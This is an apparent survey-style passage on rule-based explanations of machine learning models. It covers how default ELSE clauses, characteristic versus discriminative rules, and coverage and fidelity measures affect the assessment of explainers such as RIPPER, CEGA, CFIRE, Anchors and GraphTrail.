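
### What an incomplete rule leaves in the default

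The complementarity argument is valid for exact rules. "IF φ THEN class 1" means only that φ is sufficient for class 1, and "ELSE class 0" adds the claim that φ is also necessary. If the rules are incomplete, the default includes both true negatives and missed positives. In the loan example, the explanation doesn't distinguish the 10 missed refusals from the 66 applications that the model grants.

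In the notation introduced earlier, the share of default answers that are right is

(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − r)].

If r = 1, so that the rules fire on every case in class 1, this share is 100% whatever the value of f. Rules that fire too often cause other errors, but a case where no rule fires is misleading only if it is a missed positive.

However, a high share of correct default answers doesn't show that the rules are complete. If class 1 makes up 5% of the instances and the rules cover half of it without ever firing on class 0, the default is right 97% of the time, even though half of class 1 is missing from the explanation. To check completeness, we need r, the class coverage of class 1.

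A defender of one-sided rules can fairly reply that the remedy is to find the missing refusal rules, and that grant rules would not help. Separate-and-conquer learners do keep adding rules for the same class, but most stop on purpose before they have covered all of it. CN2 stops when no candidate rule is good enough, and IREP stops when its latest rule is wrong on more than half of the pruning examples it covers. RIPPER stops when the total number of bits needed to encode the rules and the examples exceeds the lowest total so far by more than 64, or when it runs out of positive examples. These stopping criteria are sensible ways to keep a classifier from fitting noise in its training data, but in an explanation they leave the cases that are hardest to describe to the default.

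Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and many settings for the minimum number of posts that a rule must cover correctly. They kept the rules that best matched the network's predictions and were not looking for rules that would transfer to other tasks. Averaged over the four topics, the selected rules are right 95% of the time when they fire, but they cover only 69% of the posts that the network assigns to the topic. The rest fall to the else line, which for electronics means 147 posts, or 36% of the class.

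They also produced a second version of the rules, using another method to select the words. The counts for three of the topics are similar.

| Topic | Posts in the else line | Missed posts of the topic | Default answers that are right | Share of the topic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 1,326 | 81 | 94% | 24% |
| Medicine | 1,270 | 123 | 90% | 30% |
| Electronics | 1,296 | 152 | 88% | 37% |

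Space is the easiest topic to describe because single words such as "orbit" or "nasa" often identify it. Even for space, the rules miss about a quarter of the class, while the default answer is right 94% of the time.

The default also makes different explanations look alike. Sushil and colleagues compared their selected electronics rules with other rule sets that scored almost as well. On average, only 52% of the rules matched exactly, but the rule sets classified 94% of the posts the same way. They take this agreement as a sign of consistency, and some of it must be. But the selected rules fire on only 298 of the 1,579 posts. Two rule sets that each fired on 298 posts, with no post in common, would still agree on 62% of all posts because both would label those posts "others" by default.

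RIPPER gives the majority class only an "else" clause, but this had little effect in Sushil and colleagues' experiment. They compared each topic with the other three combined, and each topic was the smaller class, so it got its own rules. An ordinary two-class model has only one comparison, so the larger class gets no rules. Sushil and colleagues add that if the data contain just one class, only the default rule fires, and they hope to try learners that can handle such problems.

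## The case for giving each class its own rule

In the loan example, applicants who get the default answer may also want to know why the model decided as it did. If the model refused them, the explanation doesn't help, because its answer is "grant". If the model granted them a loan, the answer is right, but they don't find out whether a permanent job, a clean payment record or something else worked in their favour. Learners such as RIPPER leave the larger class to the default, so most people usually get only the default answer.

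### What an answer to "why" should contain

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* refers to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thought that an explanation should answer a why-question, so a good one depends on what the person asking wants to know. When a patient catches a disease, the doctor may want to know which medical conditions contributed to it, while the patient may want to know which habits did. A bare ELSE gives both the same answer. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, who wrote the paper, also consider a model that always predicts the majority class. It is very easy to understand, but in most cases people would not find it convincing. A default is this kind of model for the instances on which no rule fires.

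Michalski distinguished discriminative from characteristic rules in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), where he also called it crucial that learned descriptions resemble the way people represent knowledge. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim use this distinction to argue for characteristic rules. They accept that discriminative rules are easier to read, but consider characteristic ones more useful for many purposes. For instance, a company that divides its customers into groups may want to know everything typical of each group, not just the few traits that tell the groups apart.

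This also answers part of the complementarity argument. Granted applicants may have more in common than the fact that they don't meet the conditions for refusal. Many may have a permanent job, for instance, but we can only find this out by looking at the granted applicants themselves, not by describing refusals in more detail.

However, someone can want richer rules without wanting rules for both classes. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim compare two rule lists for poisonous mushrooms. The first rule in one list has a single condition, a foul odour, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The other list comes from a learner that gives more weight to keeping poisonous mushrooms covered as it adds conditions. Its first rule covers 2,192 and requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The longer rule describes poisonous mushrooms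 more fully, but both lists are one-sided, with no rule for edible ones.

### One rule and a default for six countries

Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh, in *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones* (2024), show how a short rule with a default can go wrong. Their training data list the area, median age and CO₂ emissions per person of three European countries (Austria, Czechia and Slovakia) and three South American ones (Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador). A single rule classifies all six correctly: IF the area is below 184,000 km² THEN Europe, ELSE South America.

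Beck and colleagues then build a longer rule for each class. A country is European if its area is below 184,000 km², its median age is at least 36.7 and its emissions are at least 4.2 tonnes. It is South American if all three comparisons are reversed. None of the four test countries meets either rule, so the researchers assign each country to the class whose rule it comes closest to meeting.

| Test country | Small area | High median age | High emissions | One rule and a default | Nearest of two rules |
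|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | no | yes | yes | South America | Europe |
| Kosovo | yes | no | yes | Europe | Europe |
| Albania | yes | yes | no | Europe | Europe |
| Uruguay | yes | no | no | Europe | South America |

The two longer rules classify all four countries correctly, and the short rule gets two wrong. Only Germany's error comes from the default, because the short rule itself fires on Uruguay, a small South American country. Beck and colleagues point out that a different one-sided explanation would have classified all four correctly: IF the median age is high OR emissions are high THEN Europe. The South American rule isn't necessary for the nearest-rule method either. Since its conditions are the opposites of the European ones, "Europe if at least two of the three European conditions hold" gives the same answers. The example is therefore better evidence for using more features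 than for having a second rule.

With one rule and a default, Germany gets the same treatment as Brazil. Adding a second rule shows that Brazil meets every South American condition and Germany meets only one, so a reader can see that Germany is not a typical case.

Ordinary learners rarely find such rules because they compare candidates by how many positive and negative examples each one covers. Adding median age and emissions to the rule for Europe changes neither number, and learners usually keep the shorter of two tied rules.

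Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this preference with a learner that builds a logical expression for each class. One version kept the shorter expression in a tie and the other kept the longer one. On five standard datasets, neither version was clearly more accurate. But when they trained both versions on complete data and then deleted 30% of the values in the test data, the longer expressions did much better on two of the datasets. Accuracy rose from 20% with the short expressions to 47% with the long ones on a dataset of soybean diseases, and from 42% to 65% on a dataset of zoo animals. The differences on the other three datasets were much smaller, and one slightly favoured the short expressions.

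The expressions for mammals show why. The short one requires only that the animal gives milk, so it fails if that value is missing. The long one also requires, for example, that the animal breathes and has no feathers, though it contains some padding, including a clause that is true of every animal because it accepts both predators and non-predators. The experiment shows that extra conditions can make a classifier more robust. It does not compare a rule with a default, because both versions had an expression for every class, and it does not measure fidelity to another model, because it measured accuracy on the true labels.

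### CEGA: from single predictions to class descriptions

CEGA, the method of Alkhatib and colleagues, produces characteristic rules as explanations of an existing model. It works in four steps:

1. Apply a local explainer, a method that explains one prediction at a time, to a set of instances. SHAP, for example, gives each feature a score for how much it pushed the model towards or away from a class.
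2. Turn the explanations into itemsets. An itemset is a list of feature values together with a class label. With a method such as SHAP, each feature value goes into the itemset of the class it supports, so every instance yields one itemset for each class.
3. Search the itemsets for items that often occur together (association rule mining), and keep the rules that reach a minimum support and a minimum confidence.
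4. Keep only the rules with a single class label on the left and conditions on the right. If one rule's conditions are a subset of another's for the same class, and the shorter rule has higher confidence, drop the longer one.

The second step prevents a large class from crowding out a small one. Even if the model assigns 95% of instances to one class, both classes have the same number of itemsets to mine.

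CEGA can also produce discriminative rules if step 4 keeps the rules with the conditions on the left and the class on the right. Alkhatib and colleagues used this option to compare the two formats on 20 two-class datasets, with SHAP as the local explainer. One of their fidelity measures was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen instance of one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen instance of the other. The table gives each format's average rank across the datasets, where rank 1 is the better format on a dataset and rank 2 is the other.

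| Measure | Characteristic | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (AUC) | 1.275 | 1.725 |
| Fidelity (share of matching answers) | 1.175 | 1.825 |
| Number of rules (fewer is better) | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage | 1.675 | 1.325 |

Characteristic rules had a higher AUC than discriminative rules on 13 datasets and a lower one on 4, a statistically significant difference. There were also fewer of them on every dataset, sometimes far fewer, such as 7 compared with 177 for predicting income from census data. But they tended to cover fewer instances. For predicting which customers would leave a telecoms company, characteristic rules covered 74% of instances, compared with 99% for discriminative rules.

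The discriminative rules in the experiment covered both classes, as the characteristic rules did, so the result concerns the format of the rules. It isn't evidence against one-sided rules, because it doesn't show whether a default could have replaced one class's rules. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Alkhatib and colleagues tuned the confidence threshold of the characteristic rules for fidelity but fixed that of the discriminative rules at 100% to keep their number manageable.

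The fidelity scores also need careful interpretation. Alkhatib and colleagues combine the rules into a prediction with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, instead of using the answer from whichever rule fires. In the telecoms data, the characteristic rules fire on 74% of instances, yet the explanation matches the model on 85%. Either the score leaves out instances on which no rule fires, or some of those instances count as matches.

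### What the German Credit rules describe

Alkhatib and colleagues print 11 discriminative rules and 11 characteristic rules for a model that classifies loan applicants as good or bad risks. Ten of the discriminative rules are for "good". The characteristic rules are more balanced, with six for "good" and five for "bad". An applicant whom the model rates as a bad risk would find one relevant rule among the discriminative rules and five among the characteristic ones.

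This fits the claim that discriminative rules can neglect a class, but it is weak evidence. The full sets contain 110 discriminative and 29 characteristic rules. Every discriminative rule had to have 100% confidence, so the 11 in the list are tied with the rest on that measure, and a different 11 might have had a different balance of classes.

The characteristic rules are also harder to interpret than they look. "IF bad THEN credit history = no credits/all paid" has a confidence of 100%, and "IF bad THEN credit history = all paid" has a confidence of 95.3%. An applicant can have only one of these credit history values, so the confidences cannot be percentages of applicants, which would add up to 100% at most.

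CEGA's rules describe itemsets rather than applicants. When an applicant lacks a certain value of a feature, and SHAP counts its absence in favour of "good", CEGA adds that value to the applicant's itemset for "bad". So the first rule means that SHAP treated this credit history as a sign of "bad" for every applicant, including those who did not have it. It does not mean that every bad risk has this credit history. The rule gives useful information about the model, arguably more useful than a description of the applicants. But it does not give the P(conditions | class) that a reader would expect from a characteristic rule, and it cannot be used as a measure of class coverage.

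### CFIRE and the price of separate rules

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires rules for every class. Like LogicXGNN, it produces a DNF formula for each class, but it builds each formula independently. It takes the instances that the model assigns to a class and uses a local explainer to find the features that mattered for each instance. It then looks for sets of features that often matter together. For each set, it draws the smallest box (a range of values for each feature) around the relevant instances. If the box contains too many instances of other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes. Finally, CFIRE selects a few boxes that together cover the class and joins them with OR.

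Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets, seven of them with two classes, and trained 50 neural networks on each. They count an explanation as complete if it has at least one rule for every class and its precision is better than chance. One-sided rules cannot meet this standard, however well they match the model. CFIRE failed to meet the standard for 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors, which finds a rule for one prediction at a time, failed for 564 when it could use only as many rules as CFIRE, and for 65 when there was no limit.

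CEGA did badly in this test. Across the seven two-class datasets, its explanations were complete for 0% to 29% of networks. Its F-score on a blood-donation dataset was 0.09, whereas Alkhatib and colleagues report 0.83 for characteristic rules on the same data. The two studies differ in the kind of model explained and in how the data were prepared, and it is unclear which difference matters more. Still, a method designed to describe both classes evidently does not always do so.

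"At least one rule for every class" is also a weak requirement, because a rule that fires on a single instance satisfies it even if the rest of that class has no explanation.

A drawback of building the formulas separately is that they can overlap. In one explanation for the blood-donation data, the rule for class 0 requires a donated amount between 250 and 4,250. The rule for class 1 requires an amount between 1,250 and 8,500 and a recency between 1 and 4. A donor with an amount of 3,000 and a recency of 3 meets both rules. CFIRE then chooses the class of the rule that was more accurate on the sample used to extract the rules.

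In *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured how often rules for more than one class fire on the same instance, which they then call ambiguous. In a dataset of home-equity credit applications, with KernelSHAP as the local explainer, 79% of test instances were ambiguous, although the explanation's F-score was 0.87. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity even when its rules disagree about most instances, because the tie-break usually picks the right class.

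Their remedy is to count how often each rule wins the tie-break, then delete the rules with the fewest wins as long as accuracy stays within a set tolerance. The table shows the average ambiguity across the 14 datasets before pruning and the average relative change after it.

| Local explainer | Ambiguous before pruning (range) | Change with no loss of accuracy allowed | Change with a 5% loss allowed |
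|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 37% (2–88%) | −21% | −47% |
| LIME | 23% (2–49%) | −9% | −32% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23% (3–49%) | −5% | −32% |

With the 5% tolerance, pruning also removed between 31% and 45% of the rules, and the average F-score on new data fell by less than 0.1%. Much of the ambiguity therefore came from rules that were unnecessary to the explanation. But the results vary greatly between datasets. In autouniv, an artificial three-class dataset, between 38% and 59% of instances were ambiguous before pruning, depending on the local explainer, and 30–50% were still ambiguous afterward. Müller and colleagues conclude that some tasks produce rules that inherently overlap.

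Pruning could also leave a class without any rules, which CFIRE was designed to avoid. The procedure does not protect a class's last rule. If a class is small enough, deleting all its rules lowers accuracy by less than 5% and cannot increase ambiguity. The paper reports the size, F-score and ambiguity of the pruned explanations, but not whether every class still has a rule.

The larger the overlap, the stronger the argument against two-sided rules. For the donor who meets both rules, it may be useful to know that there is evidence on both sides. Müller and colleagues suggested in the 2025 paper that the rules could come with a reliability score where they conflict. But when 79% of instances are ambiguous, a rule that fires is weak evidence of the model's answer, and a shorter one-sided explanation may well be clearer.

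### Describing a class or explaining a decision

A more basic problem with characteristic rules is that something can be true of a whole class and have nothing to do with the model's decision. If the bank only takes applications from people over 18, the rules "IF grant THEN over 18" and "IF refuse THEN over 18" both have a confidence of 100%. A characteristic rule is informative about the decision only if its conditions are more common in one class than in the other, and even then the model may not use them.

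In the countries example, suppose the model we want to explain classifies countries by area alone, with a threshold of 184,000 km². If it puts Germany in South America, the correct explanation is that Germany is too large. The longer rules also include median age and emissions, so they describe the two continents better but explain the model worse, because it uses neither. Beck and colleagues were trying to build a good classifier, so they had no reason to avoid this, but it is a problem when the goal is to explain a model.

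The same applies to what *On Cognitive Preferences* calls supporting factors, which are features that do not appear in a learned rule but whose values differ strongly between the classes. Medical experts found rules more plausible with supporting factors added, although the rule does not use them to reach its answer.

CEGA and CFIRE reduce the problem by starting from features that a local explainer has marked as important to the model, so they are only as reliable as that explainer. Müller and colleagues give two CFIRE explanations of the same blood-donation network, one based on LIME and the other on Integrated Gradients. Their F-scores are almost identical (0.899 and 0.895), but recency appears only in the rule for class 1 with LIME and only in the rule for class 0 with Integrated Gradients. Although both explanations have a rule for each class, a donor would learn something different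 from each about the role of recency.

### What readers prefer

The claim that a rule for each class serves people better is partly empirical, and nobody in this literature seems to have tested it directly. Alkhatib and colleagues draw no conclusions about which format people find easier to understand and leave user studies to future work.

The most closely related large study is about rule length. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim ran five crowdsourcing experiments, in which 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments. In the first experiment, participants saw a short rule and a long rule and chose the more plausible one. They tended to prefer the longer rule when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities, where the rank correlations between length and plausibility were 0.37 and 0.20 respectively. Length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

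Part of this preference came from a misunderstanding. Some people read "A and B" as adding two groups together, when in a rule it means only the cases that belong to both. When participants in the second experiment first had to pass test questions about this, the correlation for cities disappeared and the one for mushrooms fell to 0.28. In the third experiment, participants saw each film rule's confidence (how often it was right) and support (how many films it covered). They preferred rules with higher confidence, but greater support had no detectable effect. If readers of explanations behave the same way, a very reliable rule could convince them even when it covers few instances and leaves the rest to a default.

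Smaller studies have had mixed results. *On Cognitive Preferences* cites a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred explanations that listed every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against the prediction. This is probably the closest thing to support for two-sided explanations, although it concerned evidence about single cases rather than rules for classes. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. In Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), 100 students found larger models harder to understand for contact lenses but easier for labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know something about.

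Plausibility may be the wrong thing to measure. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* warns that people who find a rule plausible have not necessarily understood it, and that the opposite is often true. One of CEGA's characteristic rules for a good credit risk is a credit history of "critical/other existing credit". Many readers would find that implausible, but it may be what the model learned.

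Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim define comprehensibility more objectively, by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new instances. One-sided rules might do rather well by that measure, since an ELSE clause is easy to apply and never conflicts with another rule. But a person can apply an ELSE clause correctly without knowing why the model grants anyone a loan.

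## The case for giving no credit when no rule fires

The refusal rule in the loan example can be a good explanation of the refusals it matches, but it explains none of the 76 applications on which it does not fire. On this view, one-sided rules are acceptable, but an instance that matches no rule is unanswered and should not count as a success.

### Silence as an abstention

Selective prediction is an area of machine learning that studies models which may decline to answer. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the usual setup. A predictor f comes with a selection function s. The system returns f(x) if s(x) = 1, and a special symbol, ⊥, if s(x) = 0. The symbol means "no answer" and is not one of the classes. Two numbers describe how well the system does:

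coverage = P(s(X) = 1)

risk = E[loss | s(X) = 1]

Coverage is the share of instances that the system answers, and risk is its average loss on those instances. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy on the answered instances is 1 minus the risk. *SelectiveNet* (2019) reports both coverage and risk, because a system can usually lower its risk by answering less often. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains how to plot the whole trade-off by varying the confidence that the system needs before it answers.

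For rules, s(x) = 1 when a rule fires, so coverage is fired coverage. Accuracy on answered instances is the rules' precision, the share of their answers that match the model's.

| Explanation | Instances answered | Answers that match the model |
|---|---|---|
| Loan rule | 24% | 83% |
| Loan rule with "ELSE grant" | 100% | 86% |
| One-sided rule, 1,000 instances | 27% | 89% |
| Two-sided rules, 1,000 instances | 76% | 92% |

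On the 1,000 instances, the two-sided explainer now scores higher than the one-sided explainer on both measures. It scored lower when only the one-sided explainer had a default.

The loan rows show that reporting two numbers is not enough. Adding the ELSE raises both, because the default is right on 66 of its 76 applications (87%), more often than the rule is right when it fires. We can detect the default's effect from the two numbers only if we have already decided to treat the default as an abstention.

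The analogy with selective classification is also imperfect, because a selective classifier abstains when its confidence is low, while one-sided rules give no answer for a whole class, including the instances that are easiest for the model to classify. Even with a perfect rule, the one-sided explainer can correctly answer at most 400 of the 1,000 instances.

### What people do when a rule does not apply

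*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) treats a case where no rule fires as an abstention. An anchor is a rule that explains a single prediction by giving conditions that almost guarantee it. In the paper's experiments, the model must give the same answer for at least 95% of similar instances that meet the conditions. For one model that classifies film reviews, the words "not" and "bad" together are an anchor for "positive". If either word is missing, the reader should not conclude "negative", because "we do not have sufficient information to know what the model will do".

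Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's answers, using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. Participants looked at ten of a model's predictions and then tried to predict its answers on ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each participant got anchors for one model and LIME explanations for the other. LIME gives each feature a weight for or against the prediction. Two more tasks used a model that answers questions about an image, with 20 questions before the explanation and 20 after.

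The researchers told participants to answer only if they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. They counted "I don't know" as uncovered and calculated precision from the other answers alone. The table gives precision, with coverage in brackets.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100% (43.1%) |
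| Rearrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| First image | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Second image | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

People shown an anchor answered less often but were nearly always right. However, LIME gave the same precision on the rearrest task with more than twice the coverage. On the income task, precision with anchors fell to 87.4% after a second explanation, slightly below LIME's 89.9%.

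Counting every "I don't know" as a wrong answer changes the ranking. The score is then precision multiplied by coverage, which on the income task is roughly 61% for LIME, 43% for anchors and 44% for no explanation. LIME scores higher than anchors on all four tasks. But people with a LIME explanation gave a confident wrong answer in about 28% of the income cases, while people with an anchor never did. A single strict score doesn't show this difference, so it seems better to report "I don't know" answers separately than to count them as errors.

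The study shows that people can treat a non-match as missing information when they have that option. No participant saw an ELSE clause, so the study did not measure how people would have done with one.

This caution leads to low coverage. For one of the rearrest models, Ribeiro and colleagues found that each anchor applied to an average of only 4.8% of test cases. They raised coverage to about half of the cases by using ten anchors chosen to cover as many as possible, without adding a default answer.

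### Measures that leave out the ELSE clause

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, use a default to classify but give it no credit when they measure how well the rules describe the classes. Three of their measures matter here. For a set of rules and N instances,

fraction uncovered = 1 − (instances on which at least one rule fires) / N

fraction overlap = the average, over all pairs of rules, of (instances on which both fire) / N

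fraction of classes = (classes that at least one rule predicts) / (all classes).

In a decision list, instances that reach the final ELSE count as uncovered, and a class that appears only in the ELSE does not count as described. Adding "ELSE grant" to the loan rule therefore changes none of its scores.

| Rules | Uncovered | Overlap | Classes with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal rule | 76% | no pairs | 50% |
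| Fifteen rules for electronics posts | 81% | 0% (ordered list) | 50% |
| Exact rules for "not a dolphin" | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Two-sided rules, 1,000 instances | 24% | 0% | 100% |

None of the three measures can replace precision. For a two-class model, one-sided rules always get 50% on the last measure. So does an empty rule, because that measure depends only on whether a rule exists. One-sided rules also achieve low overlap more easily, because they cannot contradict each other. A rule that fires on every instance leaves nothing uncovered, even if it is usually wrong.

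Measuring overall coverage and checking that every class has a rule catch different failures, because a small class can disappear from an explanation with hardly any effect on overall coverage. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases. When they removed the part of its objective that rewards having a rule for every class, the share of patients not covered by any rule rose only from 13% to 15%, but the new rules left out myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer, altogether.

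They also asked 47 students to describe diseases in words, using either a decision set or a decision list. About 81% of the descriptions based on the decision set were right, compared with 17% for the list. Students using the list often forgot that a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. A bare ELSE depends entirely on that condition, but the study compared whole formats, so it is only indirect evidence about the ELSE line.

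Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, adopted these measures but replaced "uncovered" with its complement, completeness, which is 24% for the loan rule. They added correctness (the share of the data that the rules classify correctly), fidelity and robustness to small changes in the input. Including the number of rules and their average length, they used eight measures. They applied five rule extractors to neural networks trained on 15 datasets, and no extractor was consistently best. Researchers who report several measures quite often get this result, and then have to argue about which measure matters most.

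### Scores from instances that no rule covers

Alkhatib and colleagues compared CEGA with other explainers, including GLocalX, which merges many rules for single predictions into a few general ones. They report fired coverage, which for GLocalX was close to zero on three datasets.

| Dataset | Rules | Coverage | Share of matching answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNG breast-w | 2 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
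| mc1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| socmob | 3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The naive Bayes classifier that turned the rules into predictions can return an answer even when no rule fires, so most of its answers here probably came from a fallback. On mc1 the rules fire on 3% of instances, so they can account for at most 3 of the 97 percentage points. On socmob the rules fire about as rarely, but the fallback was usually wrong, and always giving the other class would have matched the model far more often.

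The F-scores support this inference. If a method assigns every instance to the same class and is correct for a fraction a of them, its F-score averaged over the two classes is a/(1 + a). This gives 0.40 for BNG breast-w and 0.15 for socmob, the same as the F-scores in the comparison. For mc1 it gives 0.49, but the reported score is 0.53, so the two rules seem to have raised the score slightly.

High coverage does not guarantee that the rules determine the answers, either. On a chess dataset, GLocalX produced a single rule, which fired on 51% of instances. The explanation matched the model on 45% of them, with an AUC of 0.5 and an F-score of 0.31, which is again what a constant answer would get.

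Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, found a milder form of this in rule sets that people use directly as classifiers. They call it the "high accuracy-low coverage problem". They object that a person who gets the default answer cannot know the logic behind it. Their own method, GRA, looks for rules that leave few people in that position:

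1. Collect candidate rules from an ensemble of decision trees, and keep those that are accurate and short enough.
2. Choose the candidate that fires on the most instances.
3. Discard the candidates that overlap too much with the chosen rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rule set reaches its size limit or no candidates remain.

A faster variant, GDY, allows any two rules to overlap but penalises the average overlap. The table gives averages over 12 datasets. IDS is the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, and DefragTrees simplifies an ensemble of trees. Accuracy is measured against the true labels, since there is no other model to explain. The last column is accuracy minus coverage, because rules cannot be right on instances where they do not fire.

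| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Least that the default must contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 80% | 31% | 49 points |
| IDS | 82% | 35% | 47 points |
| DefragTrees | 76% | 90% | 0 |
| GDY | 84% | 91% | 0 |
| GRA | 85% | 97% | 0 |

On a thyroid dataset, RIPPER was 98% accurate with rules that fired on 9% of instances. GRA was 99% accurate with 99% coverage on the same dataset, so high accuracy did not require low coverage.

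Still, the averages need careful interpretation. RIPPER learns rules only for the smaller of two classes, so it could not reach 97% coverage without misclassifying most of the larger class. Its 31% does not separate instances its rules missed from those they correctly left uncovered. Tuning may explain some of IDS's low coverage, since Lakkaraju and colleagues accepted only settings that left at most 15% of instances uncovered. Antony and colleagues allowed a minimum accuracy as low as 60% for candidate rules, so some of GRA's extra coverage could come from fairly weak rules.

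Other researchers leave out the default. Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024), in *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, considered adding one to their method, SRules, but decided against it because, where the rules would perform badly, "we prefer not to explain". They tune SRules to maximise coverage times F-score, so it cannot score well by answering only a few easy cases. On average, the rules cover 60% of instances with an F-score of 89%. A version that searches again among the uncovered instances reaches 73% with an F-score of 91%, but needs about 17 rules instead of 11. On one medical dataset, SRules produced an average of only 1.4 rules from a random forest, so many runs must have given one rule at most. Those explanations could describe only one class, and because there is no default, the cases they miss show up as low coverage,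 which averaged 35%.

A default can also hide how many rules a reader would otherwise need. Cavalcante and Rocha define coverage as the share of test nodes on which a rule fires, where a node is one item in a network, such as a paper in a citation network. For each node, their method, AXSGC, finds a minimal set of features that fixes the model's prediction. It then trains a decision tree on these sets. A tree's rules together always cover every node, so counting the nodes covered by the ten most widely applicable rules is more informative.

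| Network | AXSGC: ten-rule coverage | AXSGC: fidelity (rules) | LogicXGNN: ten-rule coverage | LogicXGNN: fidelity (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.8% | 90.7% (77) | 34.6% | 78.6% (318) |
| Citeseer | 85.5% | 83.5% (72) | 20.4% | 76.6% (445) |
| PubMed | 98.8% | 99.9% (31) | 53.4% | 69.7% (153) |

On Citeseer, LogicXGNN matches the model on 76.6% of nodes, but its ten broadest rules cover only a fifth of them. The comparison may favor AXSGC, because AXSGC's rules test which features were needed for the model's prediction. We therefore have to run the model on a new node before we can tell whether a rule fires.

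### When a complete rule scores badly

The main objection to strict scoring is that it penalises even complete rules. The exact rules for "not a dolphin" determine the class of all 24 possible animals, but they fire on only 14, so they score 58% if an animal counts as wrong when no rule fires. Exact rules for dolphins contain the same information but score 42%, only because fewer of the animals are dolphins.

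Strict scoring gives absurd results when one class is rare. If a moderation model labels 5% of texts as harmful, a rule that identifies exactly those texts scores 5%, while a rule that calls every text safe scores 95%.

A rule can also be informative when it does not match. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* gives the rule "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". If an applicant does not meet it, a system can show which condition failed, and the applicant can question whether that condition is fair. The failed condition is the reason for the refusal if the rule is the only way to get approval, but it is at most part of the reason if the model also approves people in other ways.

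A reasonable reply is to report fidelity twice, once with the default answer and once with every case where no rule fires counted as wrong. Here are both scores for the loan model, which rejects 30% of applications.

| Explanation | With the default | Silence counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact refusal rule | 100% | 30% |
| Actual refusal rule | 86% | 20% |
| Empty rule | 70% | 0% |

The exact rule scores 100% in the first column and 30% in the second, the highest score any refusal rule could get there. The actual rule's class coverage is 20 divided by 30, or 67%. The 66-point difference between its two scores comes from the granted applications on which it does not fire. The largest possible difference is 70 points, so the rule fires wrongly on about 6% of granted applications. Both of the rule's firing rates can therefore be calculated from its two scores and the class sizes.

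## Did GraphTrail's score come from its rules?

GraphTrail explains neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. Geng and colleagues found that its rules had a fidelity of exactly 50% on BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Their measure weights both classes equally, so an empty rule with a default answer would also have scored 50%. They argue that GraphTrail gets credit for a class its rules do not describe. Geng and colleagues developed LogicXGNN, a competing explainer, so their claim is worth checking against GraphTrail's own paper and the published figures.

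### How the explainers work

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom. Each layer updates every node's numbers using its neighbours' numbers, so after three layers a node's numbers depend on all nodes up to three edges away. The network then combines all the nodes' numbers and returns a class, for example "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic".

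Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, in *GRAPHTRAIL* (2024), start from the fact that a node's final numbers depend only on its computation tree. This tree has the node at its root, the node's neighbours on the next level, their neighbours below them, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. GraphTrail works in four steps:

1. Collect all the different computation trees in the training graphs. There are at most as many trees as nodes, whereas the number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of a graph.
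2. Estimate each tree's Shapley value, which is the average improvement in the network's predictions from adding that tree to a set of other trees. Keep the trees with the highest values.
3. Search for a short formula that predicts the network's answer from which of these trees a graph contains. The formula can use AND, OR, NOT and XOR (one or the other, but not both). The search method, symbolic regression, repeatedly alters and recombines formulas and keeps the best ones.
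4. Replace each tree in the formula with a pattern that people can read, namely the neighbourhood that most often produces that tree.

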